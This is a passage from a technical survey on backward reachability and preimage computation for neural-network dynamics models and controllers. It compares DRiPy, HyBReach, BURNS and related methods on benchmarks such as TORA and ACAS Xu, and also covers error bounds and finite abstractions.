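4. Stop if (old volume ÷ new volume) − 1 is below a threshold α, or after K passes.

DRiPy starts from the whole domain and needs no control limits. The soundness proof above still applies, with the enclosures in place of linear bounds on the network. The experiments used α = 0.01 and K = 10.

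Refinement helps DRiPy for a different reason than it helps DRIP. Mixed-integer constraints can represent a ReLU network exactly, so the slack that DRiPy removes is in the enclosures of F, which fit a curve more closely over a smaller region. A neural dynamics model made only of ReLUs has no F to enclose, so the first pass would already find the smallest box around the preimage if the solver finished. Refinement could still fix the signs of more units and so make the programs easier to solve, but it couldn't tighten the box. A learned residual added to curved physics is closer to what DRiPy was built for, since the residual would enter the equations where the controller does.

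Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a method by Rober and colleagues for curved physics. HyBReach-MILP uses control limits to find a smaller region, encloses the physics again over that region, and encodes the controller exactly. The benchmarks were TORA (an actuated cart with four state variables), a unicycle model of a car (also four) and the attitude control of an aircraft (six). Each had a small, medium and large controller, and each run computed a set five steps back. The entries give time and volume:

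| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.1 s, 0.144 | 1.6 s, 0.167 | 5.2 s, 0.042 |
| TORA, medium | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| TORA, large | 1.4 s, 0.144 | 2.5 s, 0.166 | 6.7 s, 0.042 |
| Unicycle, small | 5,501 s, 1,840 | 61 s, 151 | 1,898 s, 40 |
| Unicycle, medium | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Unicycle, large | 4,740 s, 1,820 | 101 s, 151 | 1,611 s, 42 |
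| Attitude, small | 1,872 s, 373,000 | 78 s, 25,700 | 1,166 s, 125 |
| Attitude, medium | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |
| Attitude, large | 2,257 s, 373,000 | 146 s, 25,700 | 627 s, 125 |

On TORA, the easiest benchmark, HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy. Its set was also slightly tighter than DRiPy's unrefined set, because HyBReach-MILP represents the curves more precisely. Refinement took a few extra seconds and made DRiPy's set about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's. DRiPy's refined set was at least 40 times smaller than the baseline's on the unicycle and nearly 3,000 times smaller on attitude control, and it took less time to compute in both cases.

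Those large ratios partly reflect the time limit. Each solver call could last at most 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a loose one, which inflates the volume. On attitude control, Akinwande and colleagues also gave the baseline a coarser enclosure of the physics because it timed out otherwise. HyBReach-MILP might come much closer with more time.

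The attitude domain has a volume of about 593,000, and the baseline's set covers 63% of it, so it would rule out little. One pass of DRiPy reduces the coverage to 4.3%, and refinement reduces it to 0.02%. With the same solver and enclosures, refinement alone therefore shrinks the set about 200-fold on attitude control and between 3.5- and 4-fold on the other two benchmarks.

Refinement's running time is hard to predict. Refinement took 125 seconds for the medium unicycle controller but more than 1,600 for the small and large ones, because the medium one converged in far fewer passes. On attitude control, the largest controller was the fastest to refine.

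The unicycle benchmark's published domain limits the car's speed to between −1 and 1, but the car's initial speed is about 1.5. Unless the range is a misprint, the car starts outside the domain, and an outer set computed within that domain can't show that the car is safe.

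## Several steps back, with control inputs and model error

To rule out a collision within T steps, an analyst needs the states that enter U after one step, two steps and so on up to T. Let P_k be the set of states in D that the model sends into U in exactly k steps without leaving D on the way. P_1 is the preimage of U, and P_{k+1} is the preimage of P_k. A set of initial states is safe for T steps if it overlaps none of U, P_1, …, P_T. Checking P_T alone isn't enough, because a trajectory can enter U at step 3 and have left it by step 5.

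### One step at a time, or several together

Concrete analysis takes one step at a time. It computes an outer approximation of P_1, encloses it in a simple shape such as a box, uses the box as the next target, and repeats. Each problem contains one copy of the network, so the work grows linearly with the number of steps. The drawback is that any state the box adds to P_1 becomes part of the next target.

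The fold model, x' = |x| − 1 with U = [0.5, 1], shows how large the overestimate can be. P_1 consists of one interval at each end of the domain. The model sends every state into [−1, 1], which lies between those intervals, so P_2 is empty. But the interval hull of P_1 is the whole domain, and so is the hull's preimage. Concrete analysis therefore reports that any state might reach U in two steps, when none can. Storing the two intervals separately would avoid the problem here, but in a larger model the number of pieces can multiply at every step.

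Symbolic analysis keeps the constraints of several steps in one problem. For two steps of the fold model, it looks for the smallest and largest x₀ that satisfy

x₁ = |x₀| − 1,  x₂ = |x₁| − 1,  x₀, x₁ ∈ [−2, 2],  0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

No x₀ does, so the outer set is empty, which is the exact answer. The intermediate state x₁ is now a variable tied to a particular x₀ and x₂, and the computation never replaces P_1 with a box.

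Handling several steps at once makes the problem larger. Vincent and Schwager point out that T steps of a ReLU network with N hidden units and L layers amount to one network with TN hidden units and T(L − 1) + 1 layers, since each copy's output layer merges with the first layer of the next copy. A symbolic problem contains the same T copies, but it only searches for extreme states, while Reachable Polyhedral Marching enumerates the pieces of the long network. The concatenated network also drops the condition that x₁ stays in D, so its preimage can include states whose trajectories pass through regions where the model has no training data. This is harmless for an avoid proof because it only makes the set larger.

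Hybrid analysis, a compromise between concrete and symbolic analysis, takes a few concrete steps, solves one symbolic problem that spans them, and then repeats from the result.

| Method | Problem for the k-th step back | Hidden units in it | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | one copy of the model, with the previous box as target | N | relaxation and box, at every step |
| Symbolic | k copies, with U as target | kN | relaxation at every step, box only at the end |
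| Hybrid, blocks of m steps | up to m copies | up to mN | relaxation, and a box after each block |
| Exact preimage of the concatenated network | all pieces of k copies | kN | rounding only |

"Relaxation" here means linear bounds on the network or an enclosure of nonlinear physics. A mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU dynamics model exactly, so the box is the only source of error.

The choice of method depends mostly on the solver. Rober and colleagues use purely symbolic analysis when the physics is linear, because the problems are then linear programs. When the physics is nonlinear, the problems become mixed-integer programs, whose solve time can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they use concrete or hybrid analysis instead. Akinwande and colleagues describe another variant that runs the concrete analysis first, then uses each of its boxes as the domain for the corresponding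 step of the symbolic problem. The boxes contain every true solution, so this restriction loses none of them, and it allows tighter enclosures of the physics.

A forward reachability experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off between bounding all the steps jointly and bounding them one at a time. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) bounded ten steps of a neural dynamics model with three layers of 96 units, from 128 random initial sets. Joint bounding gave slightly tighter sets, but their stepwise method was about 100 times faster. The stepwise method passes a linear description of the set from step to step instead of a box, which preserves some of the correlation between variables. The network had random weights, though, and the gap in tightness could be wider for a trained model or a longer horizon.

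Sets that grow or drift can reflect the system's real behavior rather than error. Rober and colleagues used concrete analysis to go nine steps back for a ground robot with nonlinear dynamics and a learned controller, and the sets moved steadily right, away from the obstacle. Sampling showed that the robot did drive into the obstacle from some of those states. The controller was meant to output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it, both of which mean "right". Because a ReLU network is continuous, it has to output π somewhere in between, which sends the robot left, straight at the obstacle. The sets did not include any of the initial states, so the safety proof still held. For another target, the researchers added a symbolic step after every third concrete one and got tighter sets, although these still loosened with time, partly because the true sets became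 less box-shaped.

### The double integrator, and error that cutting leaves behind

Rober and colleagues compared three of their algorithms over five steps on the double integrator. The error is again the excess area relative to the tightest box around the true set, so an error of 24.5 means a box with 25.5 times the area of the tightest one.

| Algorithm | Analysis | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
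| BReach-LP | concrete | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | symbolic, in one pass | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | concrete, then symbolic over the resulting boxes | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

Handling the steps jointly accounts for most of the improvement and takes no extra time here. ReBReach-LP gains a little more from its second pass because the boxes from its first pass are smaller than the regions HyBReach-LP starts from.

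Partitioning the starting region more finely can't remove the rest of the error. With guided partitioning, HyBReach-LP took two seconds to reach the same error as a grid of 100 × 100 cells, which was still above zero. Rober and colleagues found states that satisfy every constraint in the linear programs but lie outside the true set. The programs can only require a trajectory to pass through the computed boxes, which is a looser condition than passing through the true sets.

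In the fold model, this effect is total. Cutting D at zero makes the relaxation of the first step exact, so x₁ = |x₀| − 1. For the second step, the program reuses one relaxation over the whole box around P_1, [−2, 2]. Its upper bound is the constant 1, so the program allows x₁ = 0 to move anywhere between −1 and 1, though the model maps it to −1. Every x₀ can therefore reach U in the program, and cutting D more finely for the first step does not change this.

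Relaxing the second step over [−1, 1], the true range of x₁, does help, because it makes the set empty as before. Cutting the box for the second step at zero also works. The excess left in a box matters most when the model contracts distances forward, because each step back then stretches the excess.

### A test for stopping early

Even exact sets for T steps leave step T + 1 open. Sometimes a single step back settles all of them, as it did for the ground robot that DRIP analysed. Suppose an outer set of the preimage of U lies inside U:

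1. Preimages preserve inclusion. If A ⊆ B, every state that the model sends into A also goes into B, so f⁻¹(A) ⊆ f⁻¹(B).
2. The true preimage P_1 lies in its outer set, so P_1 ⊆ U.
3. Taking preimages of both sides gives P_2 ⊆ P_1, then P_3 ⊆ P_2, and so on. Every P_k lies in U.

A trajectory that starts outside U therefore never enters it. Rober and colleagues used this test on their quadrotor. They had planned for six steps but could stop after the first because its outer set was inside the target. They state the result for the computed outer sets, but their proof covers the true preimages. A later computed set could extend outside U, because the relaxation changes with the region, but nobody needs to compute it.

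If the first set isn't inside U, concrete analysis allows a more general test. Let B be the union of U and all the outer sets computed so far. If the next outer set also lies in B, then the preimage of B lies in B, and no state outside B can ever reach U. This works because each concrete set contains the preimage of the entire previous one. Symbolic sets don't have that property, because the two-step symbolic set contains P_2 but may omit states that lead into the excess part of the one-step set. Even if the two-step set lies inside the one-step set, that proves nothing about step three. An empty symbolic set does prove that all later preimages are empty, since P_{k+1} is empty whenever P_k is. In the fold model, P_1 is not inside U, but P_2 is empty, so only the states in P_1 can ever enter U from outside.

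Even when the test succeeds, the guarantee doesn't cover trajectories that start inside U or those that leave D and come back. It also covers only the sampled moments, so a quadrotor with a one-second time step could pass through an obstacle between samples. The guarantee also depends on how U is defined. In the quadrotor experiment, the target U is a box in all six variables and includes only velocities between −1 and 1 along each axis, so a quadrotor that crosses the obstacle faster than that doesn't count as entering the target.

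### Control inputs that nobody has fixed

Now let the model be x' = f(x, u), with a control input u that can take any value in an allowed range. The preimage becomes a set of pairs:

Z = {(x, u) ∈ D : f(x, u) ∈ U}

A safety analysis needs a set of states, and there are two ways to get one from Z. One is to project Z onto x, dropping u, which gives the states from which some input leads to U. Rober and colleagues call this the backreachable set, and the region R in BReach-LP is a box around it. It is the right set when the inputs are unknown, such as when a human is steering, because any state outside it is safe at the next step whatever the input.

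The states from which every input leads to U are the ones that no controller can save. Computing them takes three operations:

1. Take the complement of Z in D, which gives the pairs that avoid U.
2. Project it onto x, which gives the states that have at least one safe input.
3. Take the complement of that among the states in the domain.

Adding an input u between −0.2 and 0.2 to the fold model gives x' = |x| − 1 + u. A pair (x, u) belongs to Z when |x| + u is between 1.5 and 2. Every state with |x| ≥ 1.3 has some input that leads to U, but only states with |x| between 1.7 and 1.8 reach U under every input. At x = 1.9, for example, the input 0.2 takes the state to 1.1, past the end of U.

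An outer set Z̄ of Z gives an outer set in both cases. In the first case, the projection of Z̄ contains the projection of Z because Z̄ contains Z. In the second, the complement of Z̄ is smaller than the complement of Z, so its projection is smaller and the final complement is larger. Any state x outside this larger set has an input u for which (x, u) is not in Z̄. That input is guaranteed to avoid U, so the computation also supplies a safe control.

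A sound overapproximation can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the convex hull of Z contains every pair with |x| ≤ 1.8 because it fills in the space between the two ends of the fold. With this hull, the three operations cannot rule out any input from x = 0 as leading to U, although the model maps x = 0 to values between −1.2 and −0.8.

The second case is also harder to compute when Z̄ is a union of many polyhedra. Projection can treat each polyhedron separately, but the complement has to consider them all together, because one polyhedron may cover half of a state's inputs and another the other half. The same problem arises at the next step. To find the states from which no controller can avoid U for two steps, the target must be the union of U and the one-step set, since some inputs may lead to U at once and others a step later.

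Alternatively, one can work backward from the safe set and find the states from which some input keeps the system in that set. Vincent and Schwager did this for their learned model of a pendulum with a motor. Each step then needs only a projection, but the preimage has to be exact or an inner approximation, because an outer approximation could include inputs that lead out of the safe set.

### Allowing for model error

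Suppose the real next state is f(x, u) + w, where the error w between model and system is always in a known set W. For a fixed input or a model without one, the two kinds of predecessor are preimages of modified targets:

may-predecessors: f⁻¹(U ⊕ −W), where U ⊕ −W = {y − w : y ∈ U, w ∈ W}

must-predecessors: f⁻¹(U ⊖ W), where U ⊖ W = {y : y + w ∈ U for every w ∈ W}

The first formula holds because f(x) + w = y for some y in U exactly when f(x) = y − w. An avoid proof uses the enlarged target. For a polyhedron Hy ≤ h, we can add to each h_j the largest value of −H_j w over W. This gives the enlarged target exactly when the polyhedron and W are both boxes, and a set containing it otherwise, so the avoid proof stays sound. All the preimage methods apply unchanged to the new target. With W = [−0.1, 0.1], the fold model's target grows from [0.5, 1] to [0.4, 1.1], which gives the same may-predecessors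 as the direct definition.

A computation over several steps needs a separate error variable for each step. The two-step program of Akinwande and colleagues has two disturbance variables, one per transition. Small errors can combine to invalidate a proof. For the fold model, P_2 is empty and stays empty while the error is below 0.25. At 0.25, the state 2 can move to 1.25 and then to 0.5, which is in U.

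If the system has a free control input, a state is lost when every input has some error that leads to U. To find these states, one enlarges the target and then applies the complement, projection and complement. For errors that enter the model in other ways, Vincent and Schwager give a more general method, from earlier work on piecewise-affine systems, that treats the error w as a further input and projects it out before u. Over several steps, the controller picks each input after seeing the effect of the previous error, so "every input" and "some error" alternate. An ordinary mixed-integer program can only determine whether some assignment of its variables satisfies the constraints, so this kind of analysis usually has to go one step at a time.

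### Where the error bound comes from

One source of W is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If L is the constant, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Suppose the model is within e of the real system at every sampled state, and every state in D is within r of a sample. The error anywhere in D is then at most

e + (L_f + L_g) r

where L_f is the constant of the network and L_g that of the real system. L_f can be bounded from the weights, but L_g is an assumption about a system that one is modelling precisely because its equations are unknown.

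The samples must also be dense. If both constants are 1 and the model fits its samples perfectly, the proof that P_2 is empty needs a sample within 0.125 of every state. Seventeen evenly spaced samples achieve this on [−2, 2]. The same spacing in six dimensions takes 17⁶, or about 24 million samples. The bound still holds far from the data, but it grows with distance and soon makes W too large to prove anything.

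Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without a Lipschitz constant, by taking a high quantile of the errors measured on held-out data. With 1,000 held-out errors and a permitted failure rate α of 0.1, the bound is the 901st smallest error. A new error is within this bound with probability at least 90%, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to learned dynamics networks in seven simulated control tasks, using forward reachability analysis.

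Bounding the error at each step separately is too weak, because a trajectory is safe only if the error stays within its bound at every step. The simplest remedy is to divide α among the steps. For 50 steps and a total of 0.1, each step gets 0.002, and a finite bound requires at least 499 held-out trajectories. Ma and colleagues also tried giving each trajectory one score, the largest of its weighted errors over time, and calibrating that score once. In their experiments the two methods gave nearly the same results in most cases, because the errors were similar from step to step.

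Their errors are the differences between the real state after t steps and the model's t-step prediction from the initial state. These bounds would fit a backward analysis that concatenates t copies of the closed loop of model and controller. If W_t is the bound, the real state can be in U after t steps only if the initial state lies in the preimage of U ⊕ −W_t under the t-copy network. Concrete analysis would instead need bounds on the one-step errors along a trajectory, which the same procedure can calibrate.

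What remains is a probability. Ma and colleagues check N sampled initial states and bound the probability that a whole trajectory is safe from below by

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

where v is the share of initial states that pass the check. With their values, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.83 even if every sampled state passes. The theorem also assumes that the error bounds hold with probability 1 − α from each individual initial state, and standard conformal prediction only ensures this on average over initial states. A backward analysis could avoid both the sampling and this assumption. If the outer sets, computed with trajectory-level error bounds, miss every possible initial state, then a trajectory can enter U only when an error exceeds its bound, and the average probability of that is at most α.

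This guarantee applies to trajectories drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, so a state outside the outer sets may still be unsafe. Backward analysis is mostly about states close to U, which a well-behaved system rarely visits, so its data may contain few or no errors measured there. Changing the controller also changes which states the system visits, so the bounds need recalibrating. Ma and colleagues collect new trajectories after every controller update during training. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees are for the learned dynamics and leave calibrated error bounds as a possible addition.

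### Inner sets for reaching a goal

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes inner sets of must-predecessors, which a goal-reaching proof needs, for systems with known nonlinear physics and a learned controller. It adapts an idea from robustness tests for image classifiers. Given a centre, a mixed-integer program finds the closest state from which the system could miss the goal. Every state nearer to the centre must reach the goal, so these states form a ball of must-predecessors. The method is sound because its enclosure of the physics can add trajectories that miss the goal but never remove any, so the ball may be too small but never too large. For the fold model with [0.5, 1] as the goal, the centre 1.75 gives a radius of 0.25 and recovers the right-hand piece of the preimage.

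Akinwande and colleagues propose three alternatives that start from an outer set. Each picks a candidate box inside that set, runs a forward analysis, and accepts the box only if its computed image lies in the goal.

- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its centre.
- CRISP samples the outer set and takes the largest box in the convex hull of the samples that reach the goal.
- CLEAN takes the largest box that contains none of the samples that miss.

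On the fold model, SHARP and CRISP would both fail. The outer box is [−2, 2], so every box that SHARP tries contains 0, which the model maps to −1. The successful samples lie at both ends, so CRISP's hull covers the gap between them. CLEAN can find one of the two pieces, and Akinwande and colleagues include it for irregular sets like this.

They compared the methods over five steps on the three benchmarks they used for outer sets, where the network is again the controller. The entries are the volumes of the inner sets and the running times for the smallest controllers:

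| Benchmark | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.00064, 33 s | 0.000019, 7 s | 0.00038, 9 s | 0.0000024, 7 s |
| Unicycle | none, 606 s | 0.0059, 158 s | 0.019, 137 s | 0.017, 50 s |
| Attitude | none, 558 s | 0.00013, 18,041 s | 0.00069, 5,297 s | 0.00041, 13,828 s |

BURNS, which Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison, found the largest set on TORA, 1.2 to 1.7 times the size of CRISP's depending on the controller, but found no set with positive volume on the other two benchmarks. On the attitude benchmark, it had trouble finding even one state that reaches the goal, because it samples the whole six-dimensional domain and ran into memory limits beyond 50 million points. The new methods sample only the outer set, which is much smaller. CRISP was the best of them except on the largest unicycle controller, where CLEAN's set was nearly twice as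 large.

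## Building a finite abstraction from preimages

The methods so far trace one target backward for a chosen number of steps, and the number of pieces in the preimage can multiply at each step. A finite abstraction limits this growth by replacing every set with the cells that cover it.

Standard tools build the graph forward, from images, but preimages give another way to build it. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists two of these standard tools, SCOTS and Flow\*, as the state of the art. SCOTS bounds how far apart nearby states can move, and Flow\* encloses trajectories in polynomials with an error margin.

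### Two ways to find the edges

The forward construction is the one Yang and colleagues use, here with an extra node for states that leave the domain:

1. For each cell c, compute an outer set Y(c) of the image f(c).
2. Add an edge from c to every cell that Y(c) meets.
3. If Y(c) extends beyond the domain D, add an edge from c to one extra node that stands for everything outside D.

The backward construction bounds the preimage of every cell:

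1. For each cell c', compute an outer set P(c') of the preimage f⁻¹(c').
2. Add an edge to c' from every cell that P(c') meets.
3. For the outside node, take the half-space beyond each face of D as a target and compute an outer set of its preimage. Add an edge to the outside node from every cell that one of these sets meets.

A box with n state variables has 2n faces, so the node for states outside it takes 2n extra preimage queries. An avoid proof can treat this node as unsafe, as Reed and colleagues do.

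With exact sets, both constructions produce the same graph. The forward rule adds an edge from c to c' when some state x in c has f(x) in c'. By the definition of the preimage, f(x) lies in c' exactly when x lies in f⁻¹(c'). Such an x therefore exists exactly when c and f⁻¹(c') overlap:

f(c) ∩ c' ≠ ∅ if and only if c ∩ f⁻¹(c') ≠ ∅

*Model Checking Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Yordanov, Batt and Belta, 2007) uses the right-hand condition to define edges. Its systems apply a different affine function on each of several polyhedra, and every ReLU dynamics model has this form. The same argument holds with a disturbance or a free control input, using the set of possible next states F(x) and the may-predecessors.

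With outer sets, the forward and backward graphs can differ, but each contains every real transition. Any edge missing from either graph is therefore spurious, and the edges in both still form a sound abstraction. In the fold model, x' = |x| − 1 on [−2, 2], each direction can remove spurious edges left by the other. Interval arithmetic gave the cell [−0.2, 0.2] a spurious edge to [−0.7, −0.2]. The backward graph lacks that edge because the exact preimage of [−0.7, −0.2] contains only states with |x| between 0.3 and 0.8. A backward method that stores each preimage as one interval would add an edge to [0.5, 1] from every cell, and forward bounds would remove most of these edges.

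An edge can pass both tests and still be spurious. The intersection applies only to target cells whose preimage the analyst has computed, because a missing edge is not evidence that the transition is impossible if nobody checked for it.

### Preimages from forward tests alone

An analyst whose tools only bound images can still compute a preimage. Luc Jaulin and Éric Walter described the procedure, called set inversion, in 1993. To find the preimage of a target T, start with the whole domain as a single box and test each box B as follows:

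- If Y(B) misses T, discard B, since no state in it moves into T.
- If Y(B) lies inside T, keep B, since every state in it moves into T.
- Otherwise, cut B in half and test both halves. If B is already narrower than a chosen limit, mark it undecided instead.

The kept boxes form an inner set of the preimage, and the kept and undecided boxes together form an outer set.

For the fold model and the target [0.5, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the image of [−2, 2] by [−1, 3]. This bound overlaps the target but isn't contained in it, so the procedure splits the interval in half. The halves [−2, 0] and [0, 2] both have the image [−1, 1], so it splits them again. It discards [−1, 0] and [0, 1], whose images lie in [−1, 0], and splits the outer boxes [−2, −1] and [1, 2] once more. If contact at a single endpoint doesn't count as overlap, it then discards [−1.5, −1] and [1, 1.5] and keeps [−2, −1.5]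 and [1.5, 2]. These two boxes are the exact preimage, and finding them took 11 image bounds.

The result is exact because the cuts happened to fall on the edges of the preimage. For the target [0.6, 1], the preimage starts at 1.6 on the right, and halving never produces a cut there. With a width limit of 0.25, the box [1.5, 1.75] stays undecided, so the outer set on that side is [1.5, 2] and the inner set is [1.75, 2]. PREMAP would find 1.6 exactly, because it computes linear bounds within each cell instead of only classifying the cell. Set inversion requires only a sound bound on the image, whatever the network's activation functions.

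### Starting from the unsafe cells

An avoid proof needs only the part of the graph that leads to U. The backward construction can build that part by itself:

1. Put every cell that meets U into a set B and into a queue.
2. Take a cell c' from the queue and compute P(c').
3. Add to B and to the queue every cell that meets P(c') and is not yet in B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

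The procedure stops because each cell enters the queue at most once. Once the queue is empty, B contains the preimages of all its cells, so no state outside B can move into it. Therefore, if no initial state lies in a cell of B, no trajectory that stays in D can enter U. The early stopping test over several steps works for the same reason.

The final set B is the backward closure of the unsafe cells. The fold model shows the procedure at work. Divide the domain into eight cells of width 0.5. The image of each is exactly one cell:

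| Cell | Interval | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, −1.5] | cell 6 |
| 2 | [−1.5, −1] | cell 5 |
| 3 | [−1, −0.5] | cell 4 |
| 4 | [−0.5, 0] | cell 3 |
| 5 | [0, 0.5] | cell 3 |
| 6 | [0.5, 1] | cell 4 |
| 7 | [1, 1.5] | cell 5 |
| 8 | [1.5, 2] | cell 6 |

Building the full graph forward takes eight image queries. The backward procedure starts from cell 6, which is U. Its preimage consists of cells 1 and 8, whose preimages are empty. The queue is empty after three preimage queries, and the closure contains cells 1, 6 and 8. The other five cells are safe for all time.

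These counts assume exact preimages. With linear bounds over the unsplit domain, the outer set for cell 6 would be the whole domain, and the closure would contain all eight cells.

They also ignore contact at shared edges. The preimage of cell 6 touches cell 7 at the point 1.5, and counting that as an overlap would again grow the closure to all eight cells. Ignoring such contact is sound here because each image lies entirely inside the cell listed for it. The only exception is at the endpoints of U. The state 1.5 belongs to cell 7, which the analysis clears, but it moves to exactly 0.5, an endpoint of U.

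Ignoring contact between an image and a cell's boundary can lose transitions when the model maps a cell to a lower-dimensional set. For example, x' = ReLU(x) sends every negative state to exactly 0. If two cells share a boundary at 0, the image of each negative cell only touches them, so ignoring contact would leave the negative cells without any successor. In *Formal Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems through Formula-Guided Refinement* (2010), Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the matrix on every piece is nonsingular, so no piece can collapse onto a shared face. A ReLU dynamics model need not satisfy that assumption.

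Stopping the search early weakens the guarantee. If the queue is processed in order, the cells still outside B after k rounds cannot reach U within k steps, but they may reach it later. In *Bracketing backward reach sets of a dynamical system*, Le Mézo, Jaulin and Zerr compute inner and outer approximations of the set of states that ever reach a target under known continuous-time dynamics, and halve the boxes that neither approximation settles. Their inner approximation is valid whenever the computation stops, but their outer one, like B, is sure to contain all such states only once nothing more can be added to it.

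### Splitting cells along preimages

An initial cell may end up in the closure because some of its states reach U, or only because the partition is too coarse. Suppose the fold model had only four cells of width 1. U would lie in [0, 1], whose preimage is [−2, −1] and [1, 2], so the closure would cover three of the four cells. It would contain the state 1.2, which moves to 0.2 and never enters U. Every edge in this graph is a real transition for some state, but the closure is too large because some states of [1, 2] enter the half of [0, 1] that is outside U.

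One remedy is to cut cells where the preimages of other cells cross them. *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm* gives the condition to aim for. A partition is stable if, for any two blocks B and B', B lies either entirely inside the preimage of B' or entirely outside it. While some pair violates the condition, replace B by two parts:

B ∩ f⁻¹(B') and B \ f⁻¹(B')

Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan published an efficient version of this procedure for finite graphs in 1987. The procedure must end on a finite graph because each split adds a block and there cannot be more blocks than nodes.

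In a stable partition of a model without inputs or disturbances, all states in a block move to the same next block, so every path in the graph corresponds to a real trajectory. Such a graph is called a bisimulation of the model, and checking any temporal property on it gives the same answer as checking the model.

The fold model reaches a stable partition after one split. The initial partition has two blocks, U and the rest of the domain. The preimage of U splits the rest into A, the states with |x| ≥ 1.5, and R = [−1.5, 0.5] ∪ [1, 1.5]. Every state in A moves to U, and every state in U or R moves to R, so the partition is stable. It has three blocks, compared with eight cells in the grid.

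Two of these blocks consist of separate intervals, and this fragmentation can be worse in higher dimensions. The preimage of a polyhedral cell under a ReLU model can contain one polyhedron for each linear piece of the network, and cutting a polyhedron out of a cell usually leaves several polyhedra. Splitting is still sound if only outer approximations of the preimages are available. The part of B outside P(B') loses its edge to B', and the part inside keeps it, although some of its states may not move to B'.

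*Minimal model generation* (Bouajjani, Fernandez and Halbwachs, 1991) presents a method for constructing the smallest such graph for a program without first building the graph of all its states. A method like this is essential for a dynamics model because the model's state space is continuous, so its full graph can't be written out first.

Yordanov, Batt and Belta combine splitting with model checking. After each split, they check the current graph against a property and its negation to sort the cells into those from which every trajectory satisfies the property, those from which none does, and those still undecided. The graph is sound at every stage, so they can stop at a limit on the number of splits and keep the cells decided so far. They used the method to find which initial states lead to each of the two equilibria in a model of two interacting genes. Yordanov and Belta's *Formal Analysis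 of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* applies the approach to two synthetic gene networks. These models are piecewise affine but are not neural networks.

Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues use a formula-guided method that splits only cells from which some paths satisfy the property and others violate it. The method can therefore finish without reaching a bisimulation. They still describe the overall method as conservative and computationally demanding.

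### Why splitting may never end

On a continuous state space, splitting can go on forever. Take the model

x' = ReLU(2x + 2) − ReLU(2x − 2) − 2, on D = [−2, 2], with U = [1, 2]

The model doubles the state and clips the result to [−2, 2]. The preimage of U = [1, 2] is [0.5, 2], which separates [0.5, 1] from the rest of the domain. The preimage of [0.5, 1] is [0.25, 0.5], whose preimage is [0.125, 0.25], and so on toward zero.

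This model has no finite stable partition, so a better order of cuts would not help. In a stable partition each block has one successor, so a path that visits a block twice before reaching U would repeat the same cycle and never reach U. With N blocks, any state that reaches U must therefore do so in fewer than N steps. But the state 2⁻ᵏ needs k steps, and k can be arbitrarily large. Any unstable equilibrium can cause this. For example, a pendulum takes longer to fall the closer it starts to perfect balance at the top.

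Stopping the splitting early doesn't make the proof succeed in this example. After k splits, the leftmost block is [−2, 2⁻ᵏ]. It contains small positive states that eventually reach U, so the graph has a path from it to U. As a result, no number of splits can prove the state −1 safe, even though it stays negative forever. A single cut at zero would prove it safe, because the model maps [−2, 0] into itself. Preimages of U never produce that cut, so it has to come from another source, such as the initial grid or a search for fixed points.

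*Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) similarly cautions that its recursive splitting may miss an exact bisimulation even when one exists. The method therefore also splits cells based on their size, so that the largest cell diameter shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The user can make the graph as fine as they want, though it may never be exact.

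Splitting does end for some stable systems. In *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2014) study linear systems with known dynamics that switch between several stable modes. They use a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory. They start with a region around the origin where the function is small, then extend the partition outward in layers. States in each new layer move inward, so preimages of cells that are already finished can divide the layer. The doubling model has no such function, because its trajectories move away from the origin.

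Counterexample-guided refinement splits cells only when the graph contains a path to U. It follows the path with real states, finds where no real trajectory can continue, and splits the cell there. This avoids refining parts of the domain that don't matter for the proof, but each round removes only some of the spurious paths.

### Rounding the state of a collision avoidance system

The largest application of unsafe-driven search in this literature is to a neural network controller. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyse the complete loop of aircraft and controller. The controller has 45 ReLU networks, and which one runs depends on the current advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The dynamics are known, and once an advisory is fixed they are linear for the following second.

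Bak and Tran change the system by rounding the state to a grid before the network sees it. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, and running the network once per cell shows which. The analysis never has to invert the network or bound it. It starts by covering all the near-collisions, states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no longer separated vertically, with 1,267,200 sets. For each set it does the following:

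1. Assume the advisory that led to this set, and apply the inverse of the linear dynamics to find the exact set of states one second earlier.
2. List the grid cells that this earlier set meets, and run the network on each one.
3. Keep the cells where the network gives the assumed advisory. If every cell agrees, continue with the earlier set in one piece. Otherwise, split it along the cell boundaries and continue with the matching parts.
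4. Stop with a warning if a matching cell is beyond the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, since encounters begin there. Stop without one if no matching cells remain.

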